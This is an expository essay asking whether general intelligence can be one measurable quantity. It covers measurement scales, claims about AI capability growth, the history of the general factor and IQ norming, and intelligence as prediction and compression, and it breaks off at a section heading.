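# Can General Intelligence Be Defined as a Single Quantity? IQ, Prediction, Goal Achievement and Explanation

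## What it would mean for intelligence to be one quantity

General intelligence is what people mean when they call someone good at mental work as a whole, not just at chess or languages. Psychologists have tried to measure it since the early twentieth century, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to build it into machines since the 1950s. Researchers have never agreed on a definition, either within or between the two fields. Most people still talk about intelligence as a quantity, like height or temperature, that one mind can have more of than another.

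Two claims of that kind were common in 2026. The first was that a machine already is, or soon will be, more intelligent than any human. Elon Musk said in January, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, that AI smarter than any human might exist by the end of the year. The second was that machine intelligence is growing exponentially. The World Economic Forum (2026) called the pace of AI progress exponential in its summary of Musk's talk.

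Comparing a mind's intelligence with a human's requires only an order, which is a rule for deciding which of two minds has more. Saying that intelligence grows exponentially also requires a way to measure how much it increases from one year to the next.

### Order, equal steps and a true zero

The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. A foot race illustrates three of his types. The finishing places form an ordinal scale. They show who beat whom but not by how much, so any relabelling that keeps the order would work equally well. The times of day at which the runners cross the line form an interval scale. Equal differences between these times represent equal gaps, but finishing at four o'clock doesn't mean taking twice as long as finishing at two. One can change the unit and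 move the zero (x′ = ax + b, with a positive) without losing information. The times elapsed since the starting gun form a ratio scale because they have a true zero. Twenty seconds is twice ten seconds, and remains so in minutes or hours. The only change that loses no information on this scale is multiplication by a positive constant.

Temperature shows how easily people confuse one type of scale with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, the ratio is 1.1, and only this ratio has a physical meaning.

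Exam marks rank candidates, but the ratios and gaps between marks depend on which questions the examiner sets. If one candidate has 80 and another 40, adding ten questions that everybody can answer changes the marks to 90 and 50, so the first is no longer twice the second. Replacing easy questions with hard ones can also widen or narrow the gap. In a later table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, Stevens listed raw scores as ordinal. He listed standard scores, which express a mark as a distance from the average, as interval, but with a question mark. IQ is a score of this sort. Psychologists rank a person within an age group on a battery of tests and convert the rank to a scale with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. This procedure gives no basis for treating an IQ of 140 as twice an IQ of 70.

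Statisticians have criticised this scheme for decades. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its users ignore both the old criticisms and newer methods of data analysis. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval*, asks whether some scales fit neither of those two types. For example, a teacher may know that the last ten marks are harder to earn than the first ten without knowing by how much. Stevens himself accepted the averaging of ordinal scores because he thought it often led to fruitful results.

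Claims about how fast intelligence grows depend on the kind of scale used to measure it. Suppose a machine's score doubles each year, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. Adding 100 to each score gives 101, 102, 104 and 108. The yearly increases are still 1, 2 and 4, so the exponential pattern remains, but the score no longer doubles. Taking the base-2 logarithm of the original scores gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is linear growth. All three series put the four years in the same order, so someone who knows only the order has no reason to prefer one series to another. Calling the growth "exponential" is meaningful only if equal differences in score represent equal differences in intelligence, and calling a machine "twice as intelligent" also requires that a score of zero mean no intelligence.

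This problem arises in current forecasts of AI. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year, which would multiply it by ten billion in a decade. If effective compute stands in for Altman's resources, intelligence on his scale would rise by ten equal steps over that decade. If capability grew in proportion to compute instead, it would rise ten-billionfold. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether growth will follow one of these patterns or fall somewhere in between. But the question has a factual answer only once somebody fixes a unit of capability. Without one,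 the two forecasts could describe the same machines.

### Some seventy definitions, and four proposals

Any unit of intelligence depends on a view of what intelligence is, and those views vary widely. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 18 definitions from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Edwin Boring defines intelligence as what intelligence tests measure. Roger Schank defines it as getting better over time, and Louis Thurstone includes the capacity to inhibit an instinctive reaction. Some of the definitions contradict each other. Arthur Jensen calls intelligence a general factor that runs through all types of performance, while Anne Anastasi denies that it is a single ability.

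Legg and Hutter picked out three recurring features in the definitions they listed: intelligence belongs to an agent dealing with an environment, it involves success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. From these they built their own definition, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This fits the AI researchers in the survey well, since most of them mention goals or success. It fits the psychologists less well. Jensen's factor and Boring's test scores involve no goal beyond doing well on the test, and Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" involves no goal at all.

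Four proposals cover most of what people mean when they treat intelligence as a quantity.

The oldest view goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others. It holds that intelligence is the general factor (g), the single statistical factor that best accounts for those positive correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A factor is an unobserved variable that statisticians posit to account for many correlations at once. Researchers often use a principal component in place of a factor. A principal component is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation among test-takers as possible.

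Another proposal equates intelligence with skill at prediction. The natural measure is predictive loss, the average number of bits by which the next observation surprises the predictor. A lower loss means better prediction. The slogan "compression is intelligence" expresses the same idea, because anyone who can predict a text well can also store it in fewer bits.

Many AI researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and consider an agent more intelligent if it can do so in many environments or with few resources. Legg and Hutter's definition stresses the range of environments, while Ray Kurzweil's, also in their survey, stresses the best use of limited resources, including time.

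The remaining view is that intelligence consists of integrating knowledge into explanations. An explanation is an account of why things are as they are, and it goes beyond a summary of past observations. In the 2007 survey, Jean Piaget comes closest to this view. He describes a mind that fits new experience into a framework and keeps changing the framework so that the experience fits.

### Four verdicts on a pocket calculator

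These proposals can lead to different conclusions about something as simple as a pocket calculator. The general factor can't be used to rate a calculator, because it is a pattern in how scores vary across many people and many tests. A calculator would get full marks in arithmetic but couldn't attempt any of the other tests.

The calculator predicts the answers to sums within its range perfectly. For "34 × 182 =", it gives 6188, with a loss of zero bits. But it can't predict the second half of an English sentence from the first. Its average loss therefore depends on what share of the test is sums, which someone has to choose.

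Goal-based definitions give different results for the calculator. It is highly intelligent by Kurzweil's standard, since it multiplies in a fraction of a second on a small battery. By Legg and Hutter's, it has almost no intelligence, because there are hardly any environments in which it can do anything. If intelligence lies in explanation, the calculator has none, because it carries digits correctly but contains no account of why carrying works.

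A more recent measure, proposed in Choi's *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), defines a system's intelligence density as log N / C, where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and C is the length of its full description. A stored table of the hundred single-digit products takes about 700 bits, which gives a density of about 0.01, and the density falls as the table grows. An adding circuit has a higher density, but it needs roughly twice as many gates for numbers twice as long, so its density stays constant. A multiplication program of fixed length can multiply numbers of any length, so its density grows without limit as the numbers get longer. For Choi, only the program "knows" arithmetic. Two calculators that display identical answers could therefore differ in whether they "know" arithmetic, depending on what is inside them.

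Most people would find it odd to call either one intelligent. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Pei Wang, gives that reaction some weight. It distinguishes a dictionary definition, which records how people use a word, from a working definition, which proposes a use for it. Wang judges working definitions by four criteria taken from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which are similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness for research, and simplicity. To illustrate similarity, Wang notes that most people do not consider a conventional program for sorting or arithmetic intelligent, so ranking such a program highly counts against a definition. Choi's measure is exact and fairly simple, but it departs from ordinary usage. Choi would reply that the density always refers to one domain, such as arithmetic or chess. That is a fair defence, but it means the measure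 does not provide a single number for the whole mind.

The criteria do rule out some definitions. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives the example of defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres. This definition is exact and simple and has a ratio scale, but it has nothing to do with intelligence. Chen then applies the four criteria to six serious candidates, including IQ and prediction, and favours prediction, though only after adding the ability to benefit from one's predictions. Others could reasonably choose differently. Pei Wang concedes that the criteria conflict and that each researcher weights them subjectively, so definitions of intelligence have no neutral total score either.

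### Three questions to keep apart

What intelligence is, whether it has one dimension, and whether that dimension has units are separate questions. In a decathlon, everyone agrees on what the athletes are doing, and each event is measured in metres or seconds. But the overall winner depends on a points table, and a different table could produce a different winner. Chen compares calculating an IQ to this kind of scoring. The Mohs scale, by contrast, ranks minerals in a single order of hardness from 1 to 10, but equal steps on the scale don't represent equal differences in hardness.

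Even claiming that a machine is more intelligent than a person can raise the question of whether intelligence is one quantity. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), argued for such a claim one task at a time. One model often wrote better small blocks of code than he did, another beat him at programming graphics chips, and a third, directing a team of other models, built a faster server than he could have built in the time. A machine that won at every task would rank above the person without any weighting of the tasks, but if it wins at some and loses at others, somebody has to decide how much each task counts.

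*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) rejects the single dimension. It treats intelligence as a space of competencies in which a bacterium, a crow, a child and a language model occupy different regions that cannot be ranked. Human test scores support a position between this view and a single quantity. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first principal component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in these scores. One number therefore captures much of the variation but leaves about half unaccounted for. This result comes from people, and machines need not show the same pattern.

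Units are harder still. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). A factor of a thousand only makes sense on a scale with a true zero. Musk also forecast in Davos that AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively by about 2031. That comparison requires either a way to add up the intelligence of eight billion people or a decision to rank humanity as a single contestant. Stevens thought psychologists could do without a zero because the people they test all have a large amount of intelligence compared with the differences between them. He described intelligence scales as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales. Such scales were enough for the tests of his day, which only had to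 compare one person with another.

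## One factor in human test scores, 1904 to the present

The general factor came out of a comparison of schoolboys. In 1904 Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, reported on 33 boys at an English preparatory school. He took their class rankings in classics, French, English and mathematics, and obtained a ranking of their musical ability. He also used a monochord, an instrument with a single stretched string, to measure how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. Older boys tend to rank higher in a school regardless of ability, so he adjusted each boy's class ranking for age. He left the eleven boys who had no music lessons out of comparisons involving pitch, because practice improves pitch discrimination.

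All fifteen correlations were positive, ranging from 0.83 between classics and French to 0.40 between pitch and music. A boy's ear for pitch predicted his performance in classics (0.66) better than his performance in music. The order of the correlations struck Spearman most, and he called it a hierarchy. Classics correlated 0.78 with English, 0.70 with mathematics, 0.66 with pitch and 0.63 with music, and the subjects fell in much the same order when ranked by their correlations with French or English.

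He explained it by splitting every score into two parts. One part comes from a general ability that all the tests draw on, and the other from something peculiar to the one test. If xᵢ is a person's score on test i, measured in standard deviations from the average, then

xᵢ = λᵢg + sᵢ

where g is the person's general ability, sᵢ is the specific part, and λᵢ (the test's loading) is the correlation between the test and g. The specific parts have nothing to do with g or with one another, so two tests can correlate only because both depend on g. To find the correlation, multiply the two scores together and average over everybody. Every term with a specific part in it averages to zero, and the average of g² is 1 in these units, which leaves rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ.

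Take four tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The model gives six correlations.

| Pair of tests | Product of loadings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 |

We can multiply the correlations in pairs so that each test appears once. r₁₂ × r₃₄ is 0.72 × 0.42, or 0.3024, and r₁₃ × r₂₄ is 0.63 × 0.48, which is also 0.3024. The results must be equal because each is the product of all four loadings. Spearman came to treat this equality as the mark of a single factor. The correlations from his own sample of boys come fairly close to it. For classics, French, English and mathematics, two of the products are 0.53 and 0.52, and the third is 0.47. With 33 boys, chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

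Errors of measurement lower correlations, so Spearman divided each observed correlation by an estimate of how consistent the underlying measurements were. At a village school in Berkshire, the children's ratings for intelligence had an average correlation of 0.38 with their skill at telling apart sounds, shades and weights. The correction raised this to slightly above 1, a value no true correlation can have. He averaged it with the results of another method, got 1.00, and concluded that what the various kinds of intelligence had in common was identical to what the senses had in common. A corrected correlation above 1 is better read as a sign of noisy data. Spearman did find limits to the general factor, estimating that about a quarter of what two Latin papers had in common was unrelated to French.

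### The same correlations from dice

Overlapping sets of dice can produce the same hierarchy, as Thomson (1916) showed in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*. Each imaginary boy's marks on ten imaginary tests came from a throw of 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test each. The other 36 each counted towards several tests but never more than five, so no die affected all ten. Thomson and his students threw the dice for 36 boys, 5,220 dice in all, and applied Spearman's own check to the marks. The check should give 1 when there is a single general factor. It gave an average of 1.04, and 1.01 in a stricter version.

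Thomson showed that Spearman's calculations can't distinguish a general factor from overlapping narrower ones, but he warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction. He estimated that an investigator would need to test more than a thousand people before beginning to guess which had produced a given set of correlations.

He had fixed the overlaps among the dice by hand, and Spearman objected to this. Thomson's later theory left them to chance. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, a critical history of the dispute, sets out the mature version. The mind contains a very large number of independent elements, which Thomson called bonds and declined to identify with anything in particular. Each test draws on a random share of them. If test i uses a share pᵢ of N elements and test j uses a share pⱼ, they will on average have pᵢpⱼN elements in common. Thomson's formula for dice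 makes the correlation equal to the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two totals. So

r = pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

Suppose there are 10,000 elements and the four tests use shares of 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36. Test 1 draws on 8,100 elements and test 2 on 6,400, with an expected overlap of 5,184. Their correlation is 5,184 / 7,200, or 0.72. The other five correlations are 0.63, 0.54, 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, exactly as in Spearman's model, so the products match too. But nobody in this example has a general ability, only thousands of small separate ones. Raymond Cattell, a pupil of Spearman's, later recalled "something near panic" on first meeting Thomson's argument.

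Tredoux thinks the panic was unnecessary. He argues that if any element can help with any test, then each is already a small piece of general ability, and Thomson has assumed many small general factors instead of one large one. The algebra partly supports him. The sum of all 10,000 of a person's elements is statistically the same as g, since it correlates 0.9 with test 1, 0.8 with test 2 and so on, just as g does.

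The two theories still predict different effects from an intervention. Raising Spearman's g would raise every score in proportion to its loading. Improving one of Thomson's elements would raise only the scores on tests that use it, and two people with equal totals could get them from quite different elements. Correlations can't settle which theory is right. *Measuring mental capacity* fits both models to test scores and finds them statistically indistinguishable, although they offer radically different pictures of how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking beyond correlations to the geometry of the scores. If there were only a few factors, people's expected scores would lie on a flat surface of few dimensions, whereas with Thomson's many elements they apparently would not. The note presents this as an idea for future work, and measurement error would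 blur any such surface.

### Several abilities, with or without a top

Louis Thurstone challenged the general factor in a different way. In the 1930s he extended Spearman's mathematics to allow any number of factors, and he found seven main ones in students' test results: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. He called these primary mental abilities. On this view, a person has a profile of abilities, and most of what is interesting in it is lost in a single total.

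Spearman and Thurstone could both be right about the same data because factor analysis determines how many dimensions describe the scores but doesn't fix the directions of the axes, much as one can locate a town by going north and east or by going north-east and north-west. Spearman put one axis through the middle of all the tests. Thurstone turned the axes so that each ran close to a cluster of similar tests, which divided the general factor among the clusters. But the clusters correlate, since people with good verbal comprehension, for example, tend to reason well too. Once analysts allow the primary abilities to correlate, they can extract a further factor from those correlations.

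Cattell proposed two broad abilities. Fluid ability is skill at solving unfamiliar problems, and crystallised ability is the use of acquired knowledge. His student John Horn added further broad abilities and rejected a general factor above them. John Carroll restored the general factor in his 1993 survey of several decades of factor studies. He found a hierarchy with narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and crystallised knowledge in the middle, and the general factor, g, at the top. Psychologists now combine these schemes in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which is the usual way to classify human abilities, though some of its users omit g.

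A hierarchy of this sort still allows a single number, the score at the top level, but it also shows how much that number leaves out. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) found that the abilities below the top are more than noise around g, since different tests give consistent results for these abilities and measure them about as reliably as they measure g.

### Correlations that grow, and processes that overlap

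A factor analysis shows that a set of scores can be summarised by one number, and psychologists often then suppose that something in the mind corresponds to that number. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues consider g well established as a statistic, the outcome of a factor analysis, but much more controversial as a psychological or biological cause, such as mental energy, processing speed or brain size.

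Their own account does without the cause. They ask the reader to imagine a survey of small lakes, covering water quality and the numbers and variety of plants and animals. If good lakes were better on every measure, a factor analysis would yield a general factor for lakes. An ecologist would not go looking for lake energy, since clean water helps plants, plants help fish, and each part improves the rest. The mind may develop in the same way. Better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, and better strategies make more efficient use of short-term memory. The theory is called mutualism, and its growth equation comes from population biology:

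dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of one mental process, such as memory or perception. The first term makes it grow at a rate set by aᵢ and level off at a ceiling Kᵢ, which represents limited resources such as the size of the relevant neural system. The second term adds growth due to all the other processes, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of process j's effect on process i. a and K differ between people, but M is the same for everyone.

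Growth stops when the right-hand side reaches zero, which happens at xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. If there are only two processes and each helps the other with strength 0.2, a child whose ceilings are both 10 ends up with 12.5 on both. A child with ceilings of 14 and 10 ends up with about 16.7 and 13.3. The higher ceiling on the first process has also raised the second, from 12.5 to about 13.3, although the second process has the same ceiling in both children. Across many children whose two ceilings are unrelated and equally variable, the finished abilities would correlate at about 0.38. Van der Maas and colleagues confirm with computer simulations of many processes that all the abilities correlate positively, even when some of the links are absent or harmful, and although no variable in the equation stands for general intelligence.

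*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) builds on Thomson's overlaps but gives them more structure. In Burgoyne's (2022) summary, all mental tests draw on one pool of general processes, which matter for verbal, numerical and spatial problems alike, while only tests of the same ability share the more specialised processes. The general pool explains why all tests correlate, and the specialised processes explain why similar tests cluster. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the theory, which identifies the general pool with executive attention, the processes that keep a person on task and control what they attend to.

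These processes can act as a bottleneck. Someone who loses track of problems halfway through will fail verbal ones despite a good vocabulary, and will fail spatial ones too. That would help explain why tests tend to correlate more strongly among low scorers. Kovacs and Conway also simulated scores from their theory, without including any unitary ability, and found that a standard hierarchy with g at the top fitted the results. Like Thomson's dice, the simulation proves that one can extract a g from data generated without one, but not that human test scores are generated that way.

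### What the evidence rules out

Proponents of all these theories accept the correlations, so the share of variation that g accounts for can't decide between them. The usual estimates run from a quarter to somewhat over half. Deary, a psychologist at Edinburgh, puts the figure at about 40 to 50 per cent for a varied set of tests, and Johnson and colleagues suggest roughly half. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* gives 40 to 60 per cent, but that is for the first principal component, which always captures at least as much variation as a single factor because it also picks up some of what is specific to each test. In the example of four tests, g accounts for 57.5 per cent of the variation and the first component for about 67 per cent. In seven short tests from the UK Biobank, a very large British health study, the first component captured 35.8 per cent and the factor 26.5 per cent (de la Fuente,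 Davies and colleagues, 2021, *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*).

The similarity of g across different test batteries is more informative. According to Johnson and Bouchard (2005), Horn and Cattell argued against general intelligence largely because they expected each battery to yield a different g. Johnson and colleagues tested this with 436 adults from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, including the twins' spouses and other relatives. The participants took 42 mental tests from three batteries with different emphases and no tasks in common. The researchers extracted a separate g from each battery, and the correlations between the three were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

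These are correlations between factors after the statistical model has removed measurement error. Actual scores on the three batteries would correlate less strongly. The participants' IQs also varied more than usual, with a standard deviation of 19.8 rather than 15, which tends to strengthen correlations. But *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the comparison under conditions less likely to produce high correlations, with 500 Dutch seamen of similar age and a narrower range of ability. They took five batteries, which included many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. The correlations were still at least 0.95, except those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which were as low as 0.77. That test consists of just four similar reasoning tasks about patterns.

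Together, the two studies make it hard to argue that g is an artifact of the choice of tests, provided the battery is varied. They are stronger evidence than the older finding that different methods of extracting g from the same tests agree almost perfectly. Johnson and colleagues point out that a 1938 theorem guarantees something close to that result for any large set of positively correlated scores, whatever produced them.

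Thomson's theory is still consistent with this result, however. The tests in a varied battery would together draw on nearly all the elements of the mind, so the battery's g would track a person's total across those elements. The g from another varied battery would track the same total, so the two would correlate almost perfectly. Process overlap theory predicts the same correlation if every battery draws on the same executive processes. Mutualism is also consistent with it if the links between abilities are dense enough for any broad selection of abilities to reflect the state of the whole.

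Genetic data also constrain the theories. De la Fuente and colleagues used genetic variants from across the genome to estimate how far the variants associated with high scores on one test are also associated with high scores on another. Between about 11,000 and 332,000 people had taken each of the seven tests. The genetic correlations were all positive and averaged 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the correlations between the scores themselves. A single genetic factor accounted for 58 per cent of the genetic variation overall, but for 95 per cent in a test of joining numbers and letters in alternating order and only 9 per cent in reaction time. The low figure for reaction time fits poorly with Spearman's hope that the simplest sensory tasks would best reveal the general factor.

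The study also found 30 regions of the genome associated with the general factor, and 24 whose effects across the tests didn't fit the pattern expected if they acted through g. Three regions were on both lists. One variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease was associated with most of the tests roughly in proportion to their dependence on g, but not with verbal and numerical reasoning, a test on which younger and older participants differ little. Shared schooling alone therefore can't explain the correlations between tests, and some of the genetic influences are specific. But a gene could affect one process that then helps the others to develop, as in mutualism, or a few of Thomson's elements that several tests use. De la Fuente and colleagues say that their discoveries can't determine what causes the positive correlations. Their sample included only people of European ancestry living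 in the United Kingdom.

A more direct attempt to tell whether g causes test scores or only summarizes them compares two family models. In one, genes and upbringing affect the scores only through g. In the other, they affect the scores directly, and g only summarizes the scores. *Evidence that Phenotypic g is Both Formative and Reflective* (2025) compares these models in four large samples and reports mixed results, with support for g both as a cause of the scores ("reflective") and as a summary of them ("formative").

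Thomson's model has difficulty explaining some effects of brain damage. If every test draws at random on thousands of elements spread through the mind, an injury that destroys some of them should lower nearly all scores. Yet some patients are left with very specific impairments. Van der Maas and colleagues trace this objection to Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. The objection does not apply to process overlap theory, because an injury could damage the specialised processes and leave the general ones intact. Nor does it apply to Spearman's model, which also includes specific factors.

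Jensen and Eysenck also objected that some very narrow tests load heavily on g. Vocabulary is one example, with loadings between 0.81 and 0.82 on all three batteries in the Minnesota study. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a puzzle test reputed to be the purest measure of g, had a loading of 0.67. Defining a word seems to use little of the mind. One possible reply is that learning thousands of words over many years used a great deal of it, and that the test measures the result. This reply fits mutualism better than Thomson's theory, because it depends on how abilities develop.

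The present evidence rules out wholly separate abilities and a g that changes from one varied test battery to another. A purely random version of Thomson's theory looks doubtful. Spearman's single cause, mutualism and process overlap all remain possible, alone or in combination.

### How ranks become an IQ

An IQ is meant to express a person's general level of performance as one number. The publisher of a test first gives it to a large sample, the norm group, and ranks them by total score within each age group. The publisher then converts each rank to IQ = 100 + 15z, where z is the point on the standard bell curve with the same share of people below it. For a thousand people of the same age, the conversion looks like this:

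| Place from the top | People outscored | IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 999 | 146 |
| 23rd | 977 | 130 |
| 159th | 841 | 115 |
| 500th | 500 | 100 |
| 977th | 23 | 70 |

In a group of 1,000, going from an IQ of 100 to 115 means overtaking 341 people, and going from 115 to 130 means overtaking another 136. The bell shape comes from converting ranks to IQs, so it isn't a discovery about minds. If the person in first place had answered twice as many questions correctly, their IQ would still be 146. Very high scores require very large groups. Only about one person in 32,000 ranks high enough for an IQ of 160, and the top rank among eight billion people would correspond to roughly 195. The psychologist Joel Michell objects more fundamentally that psychologists have assumed, without testing it, that abilities are quantities.

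An IQ score also depends on when the norm group was tested. The Minnesota participants had an average IQ of 118.5, but Johnson and colleagues note that this was based on norms from 1955, and the assessments ran from 1979 to 2000. Test performance rose in many countries over the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, so later test-takers score higher against an old norm group than they would against a current one. Publishers reset the average to 100 each time they draw up new norms, so a population could become much better at reasoning without its average IQ changing.

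### Predicting success

Whatever g is, IQ is useful because it predicts things outside the testing room. Its closest link is with school learning. Kaufman (2012) compared general ability with general school achievement in two large sets of American test data, one of them covering 4,969 people aged 5 to 19, and found an average correlation of 0.83. Squaring that figure shows that the two share about 69 per cent of their variation, which leaves nearly a third of the differences in achievement unaccounted for, even after the statistical model has removed measurement error. Achievement was also measured with standardised tests, which probably makes the link look closer than it would with a measure such as teachers' grades.

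The links are weaker in adult life. Tarmo Strenze's 2007 meta-analysis pooled longitudinal studies in which researchers had measured intelligence first and success later. Intelligence predicted education best, occupation less well and income least. Strenze found that it was not an overwhelmingly better predictor than school grades or parents' social position. De la Fuente and colleagues cite research linking test scores to health, everyday functioning and length of life. In their own data, the general factor had a genetic correlation of 0.48 with educational attainment and 0.26 with longevity. These figures are not negligible, but they are too small to predict much about any one person.

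These studies also measure success by standards that researchers chose. A banker who gives up a large salary to run a small farm, and is happy there, counts as a failure in a study of income. Few studies ask people what they wanted and then check whether they got it. So the evidence shows that IQ helps people reach goals that most people share, such as finishing school and staying alive, but there is much weaker evidence that it helps people reach whatever goals they have.

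Keith Stanovich, a Canadian psychologist, has long argued that IQ tests miss a large part of good thinking. In his account, they measure how well someone can reason when told to, on a problem somebody else has set, but not whether a person stops to reason unprompted, looks for evidence against a favourite opinion, or chooses worthwhile goals. He calls these qualities rationality, and has found that some of them are only weakly related to intelligence. People with high scores are often as prone as anyone to judge an argument by whether they like its conclusion, so a clever investor can skilfully defend a bad purchase. Supporters of IQ can fairly answer that many tests of rationality correlate with IQ, and that no rationality test has a comparable record of predicting how lives turn out.

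### A fact about differences between people

The statement that g accounts for half the variation in test scores means that a single dimension captures half of the differences among a certain group of people on a certain set of tests. It doesn't mean that half of anyone's thinking is general and half specialised. De la Fuente and colleagues note that the share varies with the participants and the tests.

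A person's score on this dimension is a position relative to other people. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that an IQ should be read as an index of specific abilities, not as a measure of one underlying ability. Thomson had earlier compared factors to a cost-of-living index, which can be accurate and can guide wage settlements even though it summarizes many prices and is not the price of any one thing. If Spearman was right that g is also a cause, each person has some amount of something, such as neural efficiency, that raises all their scores. Even then, factor analysis would have detected only that people have different amounts of it.

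Suppose a thousand people had identical minds, and each got the same mark as everyone else on each test. Their scores would not vary, so no statistician could extract a general factor from them, even though all of these people could read, do sums and plan a journey.

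## Intelligence as prediction, 1964 to 2026

A thousand identical minds would have no general factor, but one could still measure how well each predicts the next letter of a text, because that score doesn't depend on comparison with a group. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted an absolute measure of this kind for machines, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude. They also noticed that older tests involve a lot of prediction. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, the test taker sees a short series of shapes and chooses the one that comes next. Many answers could continue the series, but the correct one follows from the simplest pattern.

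### A predictor made of every program

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned a preference for simple patterns into a formula in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964). He considered every computer program that could have produced the data and gave each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. The prediction combines the outputs of all these programs according to their weights.

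Two programs might fit the data 010101. A 10-bit program prints 01 for ever, and a 15-bit program prints 01 three times and then only 1s. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/32,768, a ratio of 32 to 1. If no other program fitted the data, the probability that the next digit is 0 would be 32/33, or about 97 per cent. If the next digit were 1 instead, it would rule out the shorter program, and later predictions would follow the longer one.

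Some programs give probabilities instead of definite outputs. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, write the mixture in a form that covers these too:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x)

The sum runs over every predictor q that one can write in a chosen programming language. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and q(x) is the probability q gives to the whole sequence x. Since no term is negative, the sum is at least as large as any single term. Taking logarithms gives

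−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

The left side is the mixture's total surprise in bits. It never exceeds the total surprise of any rival q by more than the length of q, however long the sequence gets. If a 5,000-bit program describes the true source of a text, the mixture's total surprise is at most 5,000 bits higher than that of a predictor who knew the source from the start. Over a million letters, that is at most 0.005 bits per letter. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the total expected squared error of the mixture's probabilities is also bounded, for any source a computer could simulate.

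Nobody can run this predictor, because it would have to try every program, including those that never finish, and no general method can identify those in advance. The weights also depend on the programming language. Changing the language alters program lengths by no more than the length of a translator between the two languages. That difference can matter a lot when the data is only six digits long, though it hardly matters for a whole library of text.

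### Bits of surprise, bits of storage

A predictor's loss on an outcome is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave that outcome. If it gives the successive letters of a four-letter word probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, its losses are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, for a total of 7. A predictor that assigns equal probability to the 26 letters and the space has a loss of log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, on each letter and about 19 bits on the word.

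A method called arithmetic coding stores the word in nearly the same number of bits. It divides the line from 0 to 1 among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the stretch belonging to the actual letter, and divides that stretch among the possible second letters. After four letters, the remaining stretch is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/128 wide, and a binary number of seven digits or slightly more can identify it. The code is never more than two bits longer than the total surprise, even for a text of a million letters, and anyone with the same predictor can repeat the divisions to recover the text. Conversely, any compression program implies a prediction, because it in effect gives a high probability to a continuation that adds few bits to the file.

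So when AI companies train a language model to lower its predictive loss, they are also training a compressor.

### Hawkins, the Hutter Prize and Agüera y Arcas

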